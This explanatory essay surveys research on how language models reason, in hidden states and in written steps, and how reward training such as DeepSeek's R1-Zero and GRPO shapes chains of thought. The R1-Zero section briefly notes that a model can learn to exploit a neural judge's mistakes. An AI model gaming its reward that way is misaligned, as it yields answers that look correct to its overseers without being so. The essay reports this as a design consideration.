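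*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) tests this with a model that reasons partly in hidden states and partly in written tokens. Random noise in the hidden states harmed this model less than it did Coconut, which reasons only in hidden states. The model's written text had a much larger share of numbers than an ordinary chain of thought, and fewer function words and punctuation marks. On arithmetic problems like these, it seems worth writing down the exact values without much of the English around them.

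A token also stays in the text, where later passes can read it. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof relies on this. Each token in their construction records one change to the computer's memory, and the transformer retrieves the latest change to the memory location it needs. But the vectors in Coconut also stay in the sequence, so permanence is not a reason to prefer tokens to vectors.

Words have a practical advantage for an existing language model because it has already learned to read them, but not its own hidden states. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) made finished models run some of their layers again, with no further training. Simply repeating the layers usually made the answers worse, because the later layers had never learned to handle the result. Even with a gentler method, running all 28 layers of one small model twice cut its average score on 16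 tasks from about 56 to 28. Repeating only four middle layers improved the score slightly.

### What a word leaves out

Words have the disadvantage of carrying very little information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A vector of 4,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 64,000 bits, though much of that may be redundant. Astral Codex Ten describes language as a bottleneck because the model must compress a hundred layers of work into a word and then expand it again.

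Writing a word also commits the model to one option, which may later turn out to be wrong. A vector could in principle hold several possible next steps at once, as *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) cites a proof that a model can determine whether one point in a network of $n$ points is reachable from another in about $n$ continuous steps, compared with $n^2$ discrete tokens. The gap may be smaller, since Merrill and Sabharwal think fewer than $n^2$ tokens might be enough.

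The benefits and costs depend little on human language. The tokens in the proofs are gate outputs and machine states, such as "X42=1", rather than sentences. The invented codes of Ramji and colleagues are also discrete, so they should protect against small errors as well as English words do. English has an advantage mainly because today's models have already learned it.

### Whether training finds the steps

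Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a model may not be able to learn the steps their proofs show are possible. In the experiments with rearranged objects, researchers wrote out the chains and trained the networks to produce them.

Much depends on whether the training chains include every running result. When He and colleagues trained networks on chains that skipped some of these results, the networks did no better than chance. The networks were probably deep enough, because a four-layer network could follow about 30 moves in one pass if it was trained on every result. They also tried a different set of moves, for which a single pass can in principle give the right answer at any length. Networks without a chain were right only a quarter of the time at 128 moves, because training did not find a method that does this.

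He and colleagues also gave the problem, in words, to Qwen3, a family of openly available language models. Without a chain, no Qwen3 model got more than 3 per cent right, even with four moves. With a full chain, the largest got 62 per cent right with four moves and 29 per cent with eight. These models have far more layers than the eight-layer network that followed about 110 moves in one pass, so they probably failed without a chain because they lacked training on the task, not because they had too few layers. A chain can therefore help with problems well within a model's computational limits, if the model can manage each step but has never learned to do them all at once.

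## When does training for reward produce thinking?

Developers cannot write out the working for every task they want a model to learn, but they can often check the result and reward it. Whether the model then learns to think depends on whether training reinforces steps that earn no reward themselves. Hanna and Corrado study this question using an agent simple enough to allow proofs. In their model, training reinforces a thought only if it leads the agent to better behaviour that it can already produce, and the agent stops thinking once it has finished learning. The prediction that thinking disappears depends on assumptions that often don't hold for language models.

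### Adding thoughts to a decision problem

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. Later rewards count for less: a reward delayed by $t$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. The value of a state, $v(s)$, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its current policy.

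A thought Markov decision process adds a thought state, $\tau$, and a set of thought actions. The agent's policy uses $s$ and $\tau$ to pick either an ordinary action or a thought action. An ordinary action can change the world and earn reward, but it doesn't change $\tau$. A thought action changes only $\tau$ and earns no reward, and because it uses up a step, it delays every later reward.

The thought state $\tau$ determines the agent's policy, which is how it would act in every state of the world. Thinking switches the agent from one policy to another. In a language model, $\tau$ is the working written so far. A model that has just written "20018 + 6850 =" will continue differently from one that has not, even if the question is the same.

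Hanna and Corrado make three formal assumptions. First, taking a given thought action in a given state always leads to the same new thought state, just as adding a particular token to a text always gives the same longer text. Second, no reward is negative. Third, the agent can reach a positive reward from any state. In their model, the world also does not change while the agent thinks.

### Why the best policy never thinks

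Suppose an agent thinks $k$ times before its first move, and its rewards from that move onwards are worth $V$ when it makes the move. When it began thinking, those rewards were worth only $\gamma^k V$.

The thoughts did not change the world, so the agent could have made the same moves immediately. Doing so, and skipping any later thoughts, would have collected the same rewards at least $k$ steps sooner, for a value of at least $V$. Since $\gamma < 1$, $V$ is greater than $\gamma^k V$ whenever $V$ is positive, so the policy with the thoughts was not optimal. An agent that thinks forever does even worse, because it earns nothing when it could have earned a positive reward.

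This argument works only if the agent can store good habits under its original thought state, since an agent that never thinks never leaves that state. In Hanna and Corrado's model it always can, because the policy is in effect a table with a separate entry for every combination of $s$ and $\tau$, and learning can overwrite any entry.

### Why learning passes through thinking

An agent does not start with the best policy. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, an idealised learning procedure, because almost all model-free methods approximate it. Model-free methods learn without a model that predicts what the world will do. In each round, policy iteration calculates the value of every state under the current policy. Then, in every state, it switches to whichever single action looks best, assuming the agent follows the old policy afterwards.

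An ordinary action $a$, which leads to the state $s'$, and a thought action $c$, which leads to the thought state $\tau'$, are worth

$$q(s,\tau,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbf{E}[v(s',\tau)]\qquad\qquad q(s,\tau,c)=\gamma\,v(s,\tau')$$

where $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over the states that might follow. The thought wins only if it beats every ordinary action, including the one the agent takes at present, which is worth $v(s,\tau)$. So a necessary condition for learning to select a thought is

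$$v(s,\tau')>\frac{v(s,\tau)}{\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's habits under the new thought state must be worth over 11 per cent more than those under the present one. Hanna and Corrado state their theorem a little more weakly, as $v(s,\tau')>v(s,\tau)$, but their proof gives the stronger condition. Meeting it may not be enough, because the thought must also be worth more than the best single correction the agent could make to its behaviour.

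The same comparison determines when thinking stops. Suppose acting is worth 0.30 immediately, 0.60 after one thought, and 0.64 after two, each measured at the time of acting. The first thought is worthwhile because 0.9 × 0.60 is 0.54, which is more than 0.30. The second is not, because 0.9 × 0.64 is 0.576, which is less than the 0.60 the agent would get by acting after the first.

Hanna and Corrado conclude that a thought action amounts to a step of policy improvement in one situation. A chess program that searches ahead similarly finds a better move than its first guess without changing how it would play any other position. But the program does this by simulating the game. A thought action need not simulate anything, and it requires that the agent already behave better under another thought state. The theorem therefore explains why an agent would use this better behaviour, but not how the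 agent acquired it.

### A corridor, worked through

In Hanna and Corrado's illustration, an agent stands in a corridor of ten squares with the goal at the right-hand end. It has two thought states, and its habit is to walk away from the goal in $\tau_0$, where it starts, and towards it in $\tau_1$. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 on the step when it enters the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9.

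From three squares away, walking straight to the goal takes three steps and is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Switching to $\tau_1$ first adds a step, which reduces the value to 0.729. Taking one step towards the goal while staying in $\tau_0$ is worth 0, because the agent then follows its old habit and moves away again.

| Squares from the goal | Think first, then walk | One good step, then the old habit | Walk straight there, once learned |
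|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 0.387 | 0 | 0.430 |

After one round of policy iteration, the agent thinks first everywhere except next to the goal, where stepping in at once earns 1 and thinking first earns only 0.9. In the second round, it also stops thinking two squares away, because stepping to the square next to the goal and then into the goal is worth 0.9, while thinking first is worth 0.81. At three squares, the two options tie at 0.729. If the agent keeps its current choice when there is a tie, it thinks on that square for one more round, and walking directly spreads along the corridor one square per round. Hanna and Corrado report the same pattern, in which the agent still thinks far from the goal after four rounds and nowhere after ten.

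In this example, thinking lets the agent reach the goal from every square after a single round, while an agent with no $\tau_1$ to switch to would reach it from only one. Thinking does not lead to the best policy any sooner, because both agents learn to walk directly at the same rate of one square per round.

### The useful thought has to turn up

Policy iteration works with exact values. A real learner has to stumble on a reward before it can learn from it. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proposed a measure of how hard this is. The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps an agent must look ahead before trial runs from there can tell good moves from bad ones. For tasks where the only reward is for reaching a goal, it is at most

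$$1+\log_A\frac{\log 2T}{p}$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $T$ is the length of an attempt, and $p$ is a minimum probability that the agent's initial behaviour will reach the goal, whatever state it is in and whatever it does next.

This minimum is $p_0$ if the agent stays in its starting thought state and $p_1$ if it is in a better one, and $p_c$ is the minimum probability that it takes the thought leading from one to the other. Hanna and Corrado prove that thought actions lower the bound if $p_c\,p_1>p_0$. If $p_0$ is 1 in 1,000 and $p_1$ is 1 in 5, an agent that has the useful thought one time in ten has a combined chance of 1 in 50, which is twenty times better than not thinking. If it has the thought one time in a thousand, the combined chance is 1 in 5,000 and the condition fails. Lowering an upper limit on difficulty doesn't guarantee that the task becomes easier, but the condition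 accounts for the possibility, which exact policy iteration leaves out, that a valuable thought can be too rare for the agent to discover its value.

This is also the main weakness of Hanna and Corrado's addition test on eleven language models. For 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850, the prompt with working included every step up to "20018 + 6850 =", leaving only the last addition to the model. The researchers ran a thousand sums in each condition, but the gains show only that models do better when someone else has supplied correct working.

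The test left the models only the last of the sum's four additions, but we can roughly estimate how they would do if they did all the working themselves. If the four additions were equally hard and mistakes were independent, the chance of getting them all right would be the measured accuracy raised to the fourth power.

| Model | No working | Correct working supplied | Estimate with its own working |
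|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.06% | 96.1% | 85% |
| Llama-2-7b | 0% | 48.8% | 6% |
| Tulu-2-7b | 0.3% | 28.5% | 0.7% |

By this estimate, reward would have much to reinforce in the Qwen model and almost nothing in Tulu. Hanna and Corrado did not train any of the eleven models with reinforcement learning, so the test does not show which would have learned to write the partial sums.

### How reward multiplies a rare habit

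In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers for reward and controlled how often the models thought before that training began. The task was to compute the parity of 50 bits, that is, whether a given symbol occurs an odd number of times. Some examples gave the running result after every bit, and the rest gave only the answer.

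When a quarter of the examples included the working, the model learned to write correct working on about a quarter of its attempts. On the others it answered immediately and was right half the time, which is no better than guessing. That makes 62.5 per cent correct overall (25 per cent plus half of 75 per cent).

One of the reinforcement learning methods tested trains the model only on its correct attempts. Of these, 0.25 / 0.625 = 40 per cent contain working. If the model learns to match this proportion, the next round raises it to 57 per cent and the one after to 73 per cent. The odds of working double each round because an attempt with working is twice as likely to be right. In the experiments, accuracy measured on the model's most likely output rose quickly from chance to 100 per cent, and responses grew from 1 token to 50.

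Their analysis includes no thought state, but the mechanism is much like the one Hanna and Corrado describe. The experiment adds a reason why thinking might last. Even a shallow transformer can represent a rule that gives the parity directly, without thoughts, but learning that rule from questions and answers alone would take an unreasonable amount of training. As long as training doesn't find the direct rule, there is no better policy to replace thinking.

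Training for reward can also produce step-by-step reasoning from a much weaker starting habit than writing complete worked answers. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model sees the links of two separate chains in scrambled order and must name the last item of the chain that contains a given starting item. The paper assumes that the model begins with only a slight preference for stepping forwards along a chain over stepping backwards, and that it sometimes jumps to the other chain. It proves that rewarding only the final answer teaches the model to follow the chain reliably, step by step, provided that enough of the training problems start close to the end. Training does not settle on wandering back and forth before reaching the right end, even though that would earn the same reward.

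Without easy problems, the training time needed before the model's behaviour changes much grows exponentially with the length of the chain. To see why, suppose each step has a 20 per cent chance of being a jump that makes the model lose its place. The model will complete two steps without a jump 64 per cent of the time, but twenty steps only about 1 per cent of the time. Once it has lost its place, it is equally likely to finish on either chain. On long problems, reward therefore provides almost no information about whether stepping forwards helped.

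The proof covers a simplified one-layer transformer, but Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained it by reward on systems of equations and tested it on problems of difficulty 15. Training only on problems of that difficulty gave 52.9 per cent accuracy. Training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 gave 96.2 per cent, and a mixture that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6 per cent.

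### Four agents on a grid

Language models already have thought states, because any text they write affects what they write next. Hanna and Corrado suggest that for other agents, thinking requires earlier training on several tasks and a way for the agent to trigger what it learned by changing its own internal state.

Their grid experiment tested this idea with an agent that could move or output a label. In the first stage, a small transformer learned to imitate a player on a five-by-five grid. At each step, the player had a one-in-four chance of picking a label at random, A or B, and it then walked towards the matching corner. The trained network wandered between the corners and kept switching targets. In the second stage, the network had a new task, which was to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left one. It received a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

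Hanna and Corrado compared four agents on the second task.

| | Could output labels | Could only move |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the player first | learned fastest | learned much more slowly |
| Started from scratch | did not learn | did not learn |

Labels were useless to the agent that started from scratch. It had no learned behavior for them to trigger, and rewards were too rare for it to learn from. More surprisingly, the agent with earlier training but no labels did begin to learn. Moving down two or three times in a row made the network likely to continue to the lower right corner, so ordinary moves could partly substitute for a thought, though they were harder to discover than a single label.

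The agent that learned fastest settled on about two labels per attempt, one for each corner. The theory predicts that this number would fall to zero if the agent learned the whole route as one habit, but that did not happen in this experiment. The experiment is small, with five runs per agent. The network got the meanings of A and B from the player it imitated, so the agent only had to learn when to use them.

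### When the assumptions fail

The proof that the best policy never thinks assumes that delay reduces the value of reward, but some designs for language agents don't include this penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a research agent whose actions include searching for papers, running code and a "think" step that calls no tool. It uses a discount factor of 1, so $\gamma^k V$ equals $V$, and a policy that thinks can tie with one that doesn't.

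The size of the discount matters a great deal when a model thinks in tokens. The working in the addition example contains 47 digits and symbols. If each counts as one step, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the Qwen model's 96 per cent to less than 0.01, which is worse than the 0.05 it gets by answering at once. With a factor of 0.99 the working is worth about 0.60, and with no discount it is worth 0.96. Whether thinking fades from a language model may therefore depend largely on whether its developers penalise length.

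Negative rewards cause a different problem, because they can make thinking for ever the best strategy. Suppose every move in the corridor earns −1 until the agent reaches the goal, a common way to encourage speed. From three squares away, the direct route scores −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. Thinking earns 0, so an agent that thinks for ever scores 0 and beats every agent that moves. Hanna and Corrado rule out negative rewards to prevent this. Giving thoughts a reward of −1 as well would also work. Thinking once and then taking the direct route would score −3.44, still far better than the −10 for walking away from the goal for ever, and the agent would again think early in learning and stop later.

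Traffic, unlike text or a board game, keeps changing while the agent thinks. Hanna and Corrado mention two ways to adapt the model. If a thought takes a tenth as long as a move, it could be discounted less, by a factor of about 0.99 instead of 0.9. Thinking first from three squares away would then be worth 0.80, almost as much as the 0.81 for walking directly. Alternatively, the agent could think and act in the same step, which would remove the delay and, with it, the argument that thinking is wasteful. Neither change addresses the harder problem that the situation may be different by the time the agent finishes thinking.

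The agent in the model also sees the whole state of the world at all times, so it never needs to use thoughts as reminders, which seems to be one of the main uses of inner speech in people. An agent that saw only part of its surroundings might benefit from such reminders even if it followed the best possible policy. Hanna and Corrado leave such cases to later research.

### Agents that cannot learn everything

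The most important assumption is that the agent has room to store the best direct policy. Hanna and Corrado suggest that thinking might be more useful to an agent with limited capacity, which will meet tasks it has never learned or has forgotten. Thinking might let it combine the skills it still has to respond. They leave this as a question for later work and prove nothing about it.

If the network cannot represent the direct policy, the relevant comparison for their theorem is between thinking and the best direct policy the network can represent. Suppose a network must name the object in a given place after 128 swaps of five objects. It can only guess if it answers directly, but it is always right if it writes down one result per swap. With a discount factor of 0.99 per result, working is worth 0.28 and guessing 0.20, so the best policy available to this network includes thinking. With a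 factor of 0.98, working is worth only 0.08, and the network should guess.

In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) object to Hanna and Corrado's account, which they read as arguing that extra computation helps mainly by letting a policy draw on earlier training across many tasks. They prove that extra computation can help without such training. For any two limits on computing time that are far enough apart, there is a task for which some policy within the larger limit is optimal, while every policy within the smaller one does arbitrarily worse. The proof constructs these tasks for the purpose, so it doesn't show how common they are.

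Ghugare and colleagues also trained agents from scratch, using a small network that applies the same block of layers several times before each move. One task was Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbours. On a four-by-five board, the network solved 72.3 per cent of the training puzzles with ten rounds per move. An ordinary network with a similar number of parameters solved 1.6 per cent. A deeper network with about twice the computation and five times the parameters solved only 0.3 per cent, so more computation is not the whole explanation. Ghugare and colleagues think that repeating one block suits puzzles of this kind.

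The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Ghugare and colleagues fix the number of rounds in their experiments, so the agent never chooses between thinking and acting. Hanna and Corrado ask when an agent would learn to make that choice, and their answer still holds for an agent that can store any policy. But the objection does undermine the idea that thinking is only a stage that learners outgrow.

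Other researchers have used reward to train networks to revise their internal states. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) describes a classifier that starts with equal probabilities for every label and adjusts them step by step. The approach is similar in spirit to thought Markov decision processes, though its designers developed it independently. They note that feedback only at the end would make it harder to tell which adjustments had helped.

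In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) let the agent decide how long to think. After each round of internal refinement, it either continues or acts, up to a limit of eight rounds. The reward trains the decision to stop as well as the action, and each extra round incurs a small penalty. In principle, this flexibility is valuable. If one state in ten needs eight rounds and the others need only one, an agent that can tell them apart gives every state the rounds it needs while averaging only 1.7. Any schedule that ignores the state must do worse at the same average.

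Across twelve tasks, including robot control, mazes and a language test, the agents averaged 3.3 rounds of thinking per decision. The penalty for each round would by itself have pushed them down to one, so the extra rounds probably increased reward by more than the penalty on at least some tasks. The adaptive agent scored higher than the best network with a fixed number of rounds on seven tasks, though the difference was statistically clear on only three. It tied on one task and scored lower on four. On two of those four, the fixed-round network that beat it used a single round. The agents did their thinking in a list of 256 numbers, and the environment was paused while they did it.

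## Did language models learn to reason in words, or copy it from people?

Reward can strengthen a model's habit of thinking only if the model already thinks some of the time and performs better when it does. Language models got that habit mainly from human writing. Training for reward then made the habit more common and more productive. In a few controlled experiments, it also taught models procedures that they had almost never produced before.

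### From scratchpads to self-training

Researchers began by showing models how to write out their working. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and co-authors trained language models to put intermediate calculations in a "scratchpad" before the answer. The following year, Jason Wei and co-authors got large models to do this without further training by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Takeshi Kojima and co-authors then replaced the examples with the phrase "Let's think step by step". According to *DeepSeek-R1*, both kinds of prompt substantially improve performance on complex tasks. Kojima's five-word phrase cannot teach a model arithmetic, so it must have brought out something the model had already learned.

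Other researchers trained models on reasoning the models had written themselves. In STaR, a 2022 method by Eric Zelikman and co-authors, a model writes out reasoning for a set of questions and is then trained on the attempts that reached the right answer. Those attempts can include bad reasoning that happened to end in the right answer. Quiet-STaR, from 2024, extends the idea to ordinary text. The model writes short thoughts as it reads, and training favours those that help it predict what comes next, so the method doesn't need questions with known answers.

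### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without human demonstrations because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might stop the model from finding better ones.

DeepSeek started from a very large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It put every question into the same short template, which described an assistant that first thinks the problem through and then answers, with markers around each part. One reward was for correct results, which software checked by comparing final answers with known ones in mathematics and by running code on a set of tests in programming. A second reward, with the same weight, was for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek also chose not to use a neural network as the judge, because a model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

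To update the model, DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes 16 responses to each question, and the software compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 responses are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the reward for formatting. Each right response then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in the right responses more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If only one response is right, it scores +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek also limited the size of each update, penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference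 copy, and replaced that copy every 400 steps.

The run lasted 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7 per cent. The responses grew steadily longer, until the model was generating hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. Some of this growth depended on DeepSeek's decision to double the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped.

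The model also began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly started using the word "wait" more often. In DeepSeek's best-known example, the model stops in the middle of some algebra and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

Nature published a later version of the paper in 2025. According to a press release on Nature Asia, DeepSeek-R1, a related model that learned from thousands of demonstrations before its reward training, scored 79.8 per cent. R1-Zero came within two points of this, so demonstrations were not necessary for a high score in mathematics. DeepSeek used them largely to make the reasoning easier to read.

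But R1-Zero's prompt template included an instruction to think before answering, and the formatting reward encouraged this, so the model did not discover the strategy on its own. The reward for correct answers could affect only how long the model reasoned and in what way.

### What the base model could already do

DeepSeek attributed the model's second thoughts to reward training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked this by running DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had no reward training, on 500 mathematics questions in the same template. The model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and reminders to verify the problem. In one response, to a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The stage direction doesn't help solve the problem, so the model had presumably picked up the phrase from people's writing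 online.

R1-Zero checked its work more often than the base model, but Liu and colleagues found that its responses with self-checking were not necessarily more accurate than those without. Self-checking may still help, because a model may do it more on the problems that are hardest for it.

Base models can also look much weaker than they are if the prompt does not suit them. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on a standard set of 500 math problems.

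| Prompt given to the base model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's template | 0.0% |
| Qwen's own template | 50.6% |
| The question alone | 69.0% |

A researcher who trained this model with DeepSeek's template could report a rise from zero to 69 per cent without teaching it any mathematics. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included questions joined to their answers in the model's original training text, which would make it less of a pure base model than its name suggests.

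Even the growth in length has another possible explanation. GRPO divides each response's effect on the model by the number of tokens in the response. A wrong response of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong response of 1,000 tokens, so training discourages it less. Among right responses, this favours short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed both this division and the one by the standard deviation, wrong responses stopped getting longer and accuracy stayed about the same. Longer reasoning during training is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reason longer because it helps.

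### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

If reward works on existing habits, models with different habits should respond to it differently. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They gave the same reward training to two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both did badly at first, but Qwen finished at about 60 per cent and Llama at about 30.

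Gandhi and colleagues had counted four habits in the two models before training: checking a result, giving up on an approach that fails, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four much more often. To test whether the habits mattered, they first trained Llama on examples of them written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then trained it for reward. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better.

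Two control experiments strengthen this result. Examples with wrong answers helped Llama as much as examples with right ones, as long as they showed the habits. When the examples had empty reasoning, or placeholder tokens that matched the length of the originals, Llama's score stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent. Llama evidently lacked a way of searching for the answer, and extra tokens alone could not provide one.

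Llama also caught up when the researchers first trained it on more mathematical text from the web, selected to contain many of these habits. This is probably the most direct evidence of how human writing prepares a model for reward. When people write things like "this doesn't work, so let's try", a model trained on that text can learn a habit that reward later strengthens.

As Llama was trained with reward, it checked and backtracked more, but it set fewer subgoals and worked backwards less, even though the examples had taught those habits too. Early in training, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but it gradually shifted to just trying one combination after another until it found the answer.

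### Giving the base model more attempts

A single attempt can hide what a model is able to do. Researchers therefore use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If its chance of success on one attempt is $p$, and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

In a made-up example, the base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After reward training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

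| | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, first problem | 10% | nearly 100% |
| Base model, second problem | 2% | 92% |
| **Base model, average** | **6%** | **96%** |
| Trained model, first problem | 90% | 100% |
| Trained model, second problem | 0% | 0% |
| **Trained model, average** | **45%** | **50%** |

On one attempt, the trained model is far better. With 128, the base model wins because it still has some chance on both problems.

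Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another run, reward training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reward training makes good reasoning easier to find but does not create new kinds of reasoning.

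A model may guess the right answer if it has enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's working for 25 school-level problems that it solved less than 5 per cent of the time. For 24 of them, at least one response contained valid reasoning. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a program has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues have weaker evidence for their claim that the trained models' reasoning was already likely under the base model, because that comparison used only two competition problems.

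Later work mostly agrees. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The base model solved 23.5 per cent of them on one attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The trained model failed all ten problems that the base model had failed. The team cancelled a longer training run as a result, though it acknowledges that 30 problems is a small sample and that a different method might do better.

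Base models also fail for reasons unrelated to reasoning, such as running out of tokens. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore credits reward training with new knowledge only where the base model finishes all eight attempts at a problem and gets every one wrong. The study attributes most of the gains to finishing and reliability. But a model that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, so some of the few apparent cases of new knowledge are probably problems the base model could already solve occasionally.

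Researchers who looked inside the models disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reward training changed what models wrote but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that appeared only after such training, and presents them as evidence of new reasoning. But one of these responds to the standard phrase for announcing a final answer and another to "we can write", so the features may reflect a new way of writing up solutions more than a new way of finding them.

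### Procedures the base model almost never produced

Supporters of the opposite view often cite ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks and periodically replaced the reference copy. ProRL reports that the model learned to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with many attempts. It is hard to be sure such an ability is new, because nobody knows everything in a large model's original training data.

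Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this difficulty by using a small artificial task for which they knew all the training data. They trained a 12-layer network on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. One rule lets the network replace "dff" with "b". The training text showed chains of single steps, some making a string longer and others making it shorter. In the reward stage, the network had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens. Its reward depended on the final letter and on writing the steps in the right format. The harder problems needed more single steps than would fit in 256 tokens.

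The network solved none of the 32 hardest test problems before reward training, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, so when the rules allowed "ae" to become "c" and then "bc" to become "a", it could turn "bae" straight into "a", which no example in its training text had shown. It relied on single steps at first, but used combined steps more often after about 12,500 rounds of training. By the end it was mostly reusing combinations it had found earlier.

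Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with training only on successful attempts, as STaR does. That method improved faster at first but then stalled, because it copied everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps. GRPO also learns from failures. For example, an invalid shortcut might appear in 2 of 4 successful attempts and 9 of 12 failed ones. Copying the successes would teach the network to use the shortcut. In GRPO, the two successes would contribute 2 × 1.73 = 3.5 in favour of the shortcut and the nine failures 9 × 0.58 = 5.2 against it, so the network would learn to avoid it.

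The network's earlier training text still mattered. The network learned few combinations if the shortening steps in that text were mostly isolated, and many more if they tended to follow one another. Adding more shortening steps without longer runs of them did not help.

They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. After they taught it to remove one gate at a time, it could solve 39 of 40 circuits whose solutions by this method fit within the token limit, but hardly any of the longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After reward training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 on four increasingly hard sets, with 16 attempts each. All of these solutions used a valid combined step. The model also learned to replace "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, which is correct because "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false. Nobody had demonstrated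 this rule, and the reward stage had never required it.

This is the best evidence that training with reward can do more than reinforce solutions the base model already had. But the tight token limit may exaggerate the change, because the starting models might have solved some of these problems step by step if they had been allowed more tokens.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, tried R1-Zero's approach on a model with a trillion parameters. After the first stage of reward training, it scored 84.2 per cent on the 2026 AIME, while a version about a tenth of the size scored 65.3 per cent. They think that training first extends what the model can do and then makes it more reliable within the new limits. But they describe the first phase as unlocking "dormant pathways", which sounds more like bringing out abilities than creating them. They also chose to give more weight to long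 correct responses at this stage, which partly explains why responses grew longer.

### When is an ability new?

Part of the disagreement is about what to call an ability that was possible but extremely unlikely before reward training. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. It will get all 50 right about once in 70,000 attempts, so in a test with 1,024 attempts it will nearly always fail every time and appear unable to solve the problem. If reward training raises its accuracy on each step to 99 per cent, it will solve the problem 61 per cent of the time.

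*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the model can now do something it could not do in practice before, even though it has learned no new kind of step. The paper counts this as a new capability but not as new knowledge. That seems reasonable, because a person who can reliably do long division has an ability that someone who gets lost halfway through lacks, even if both know their times tables.

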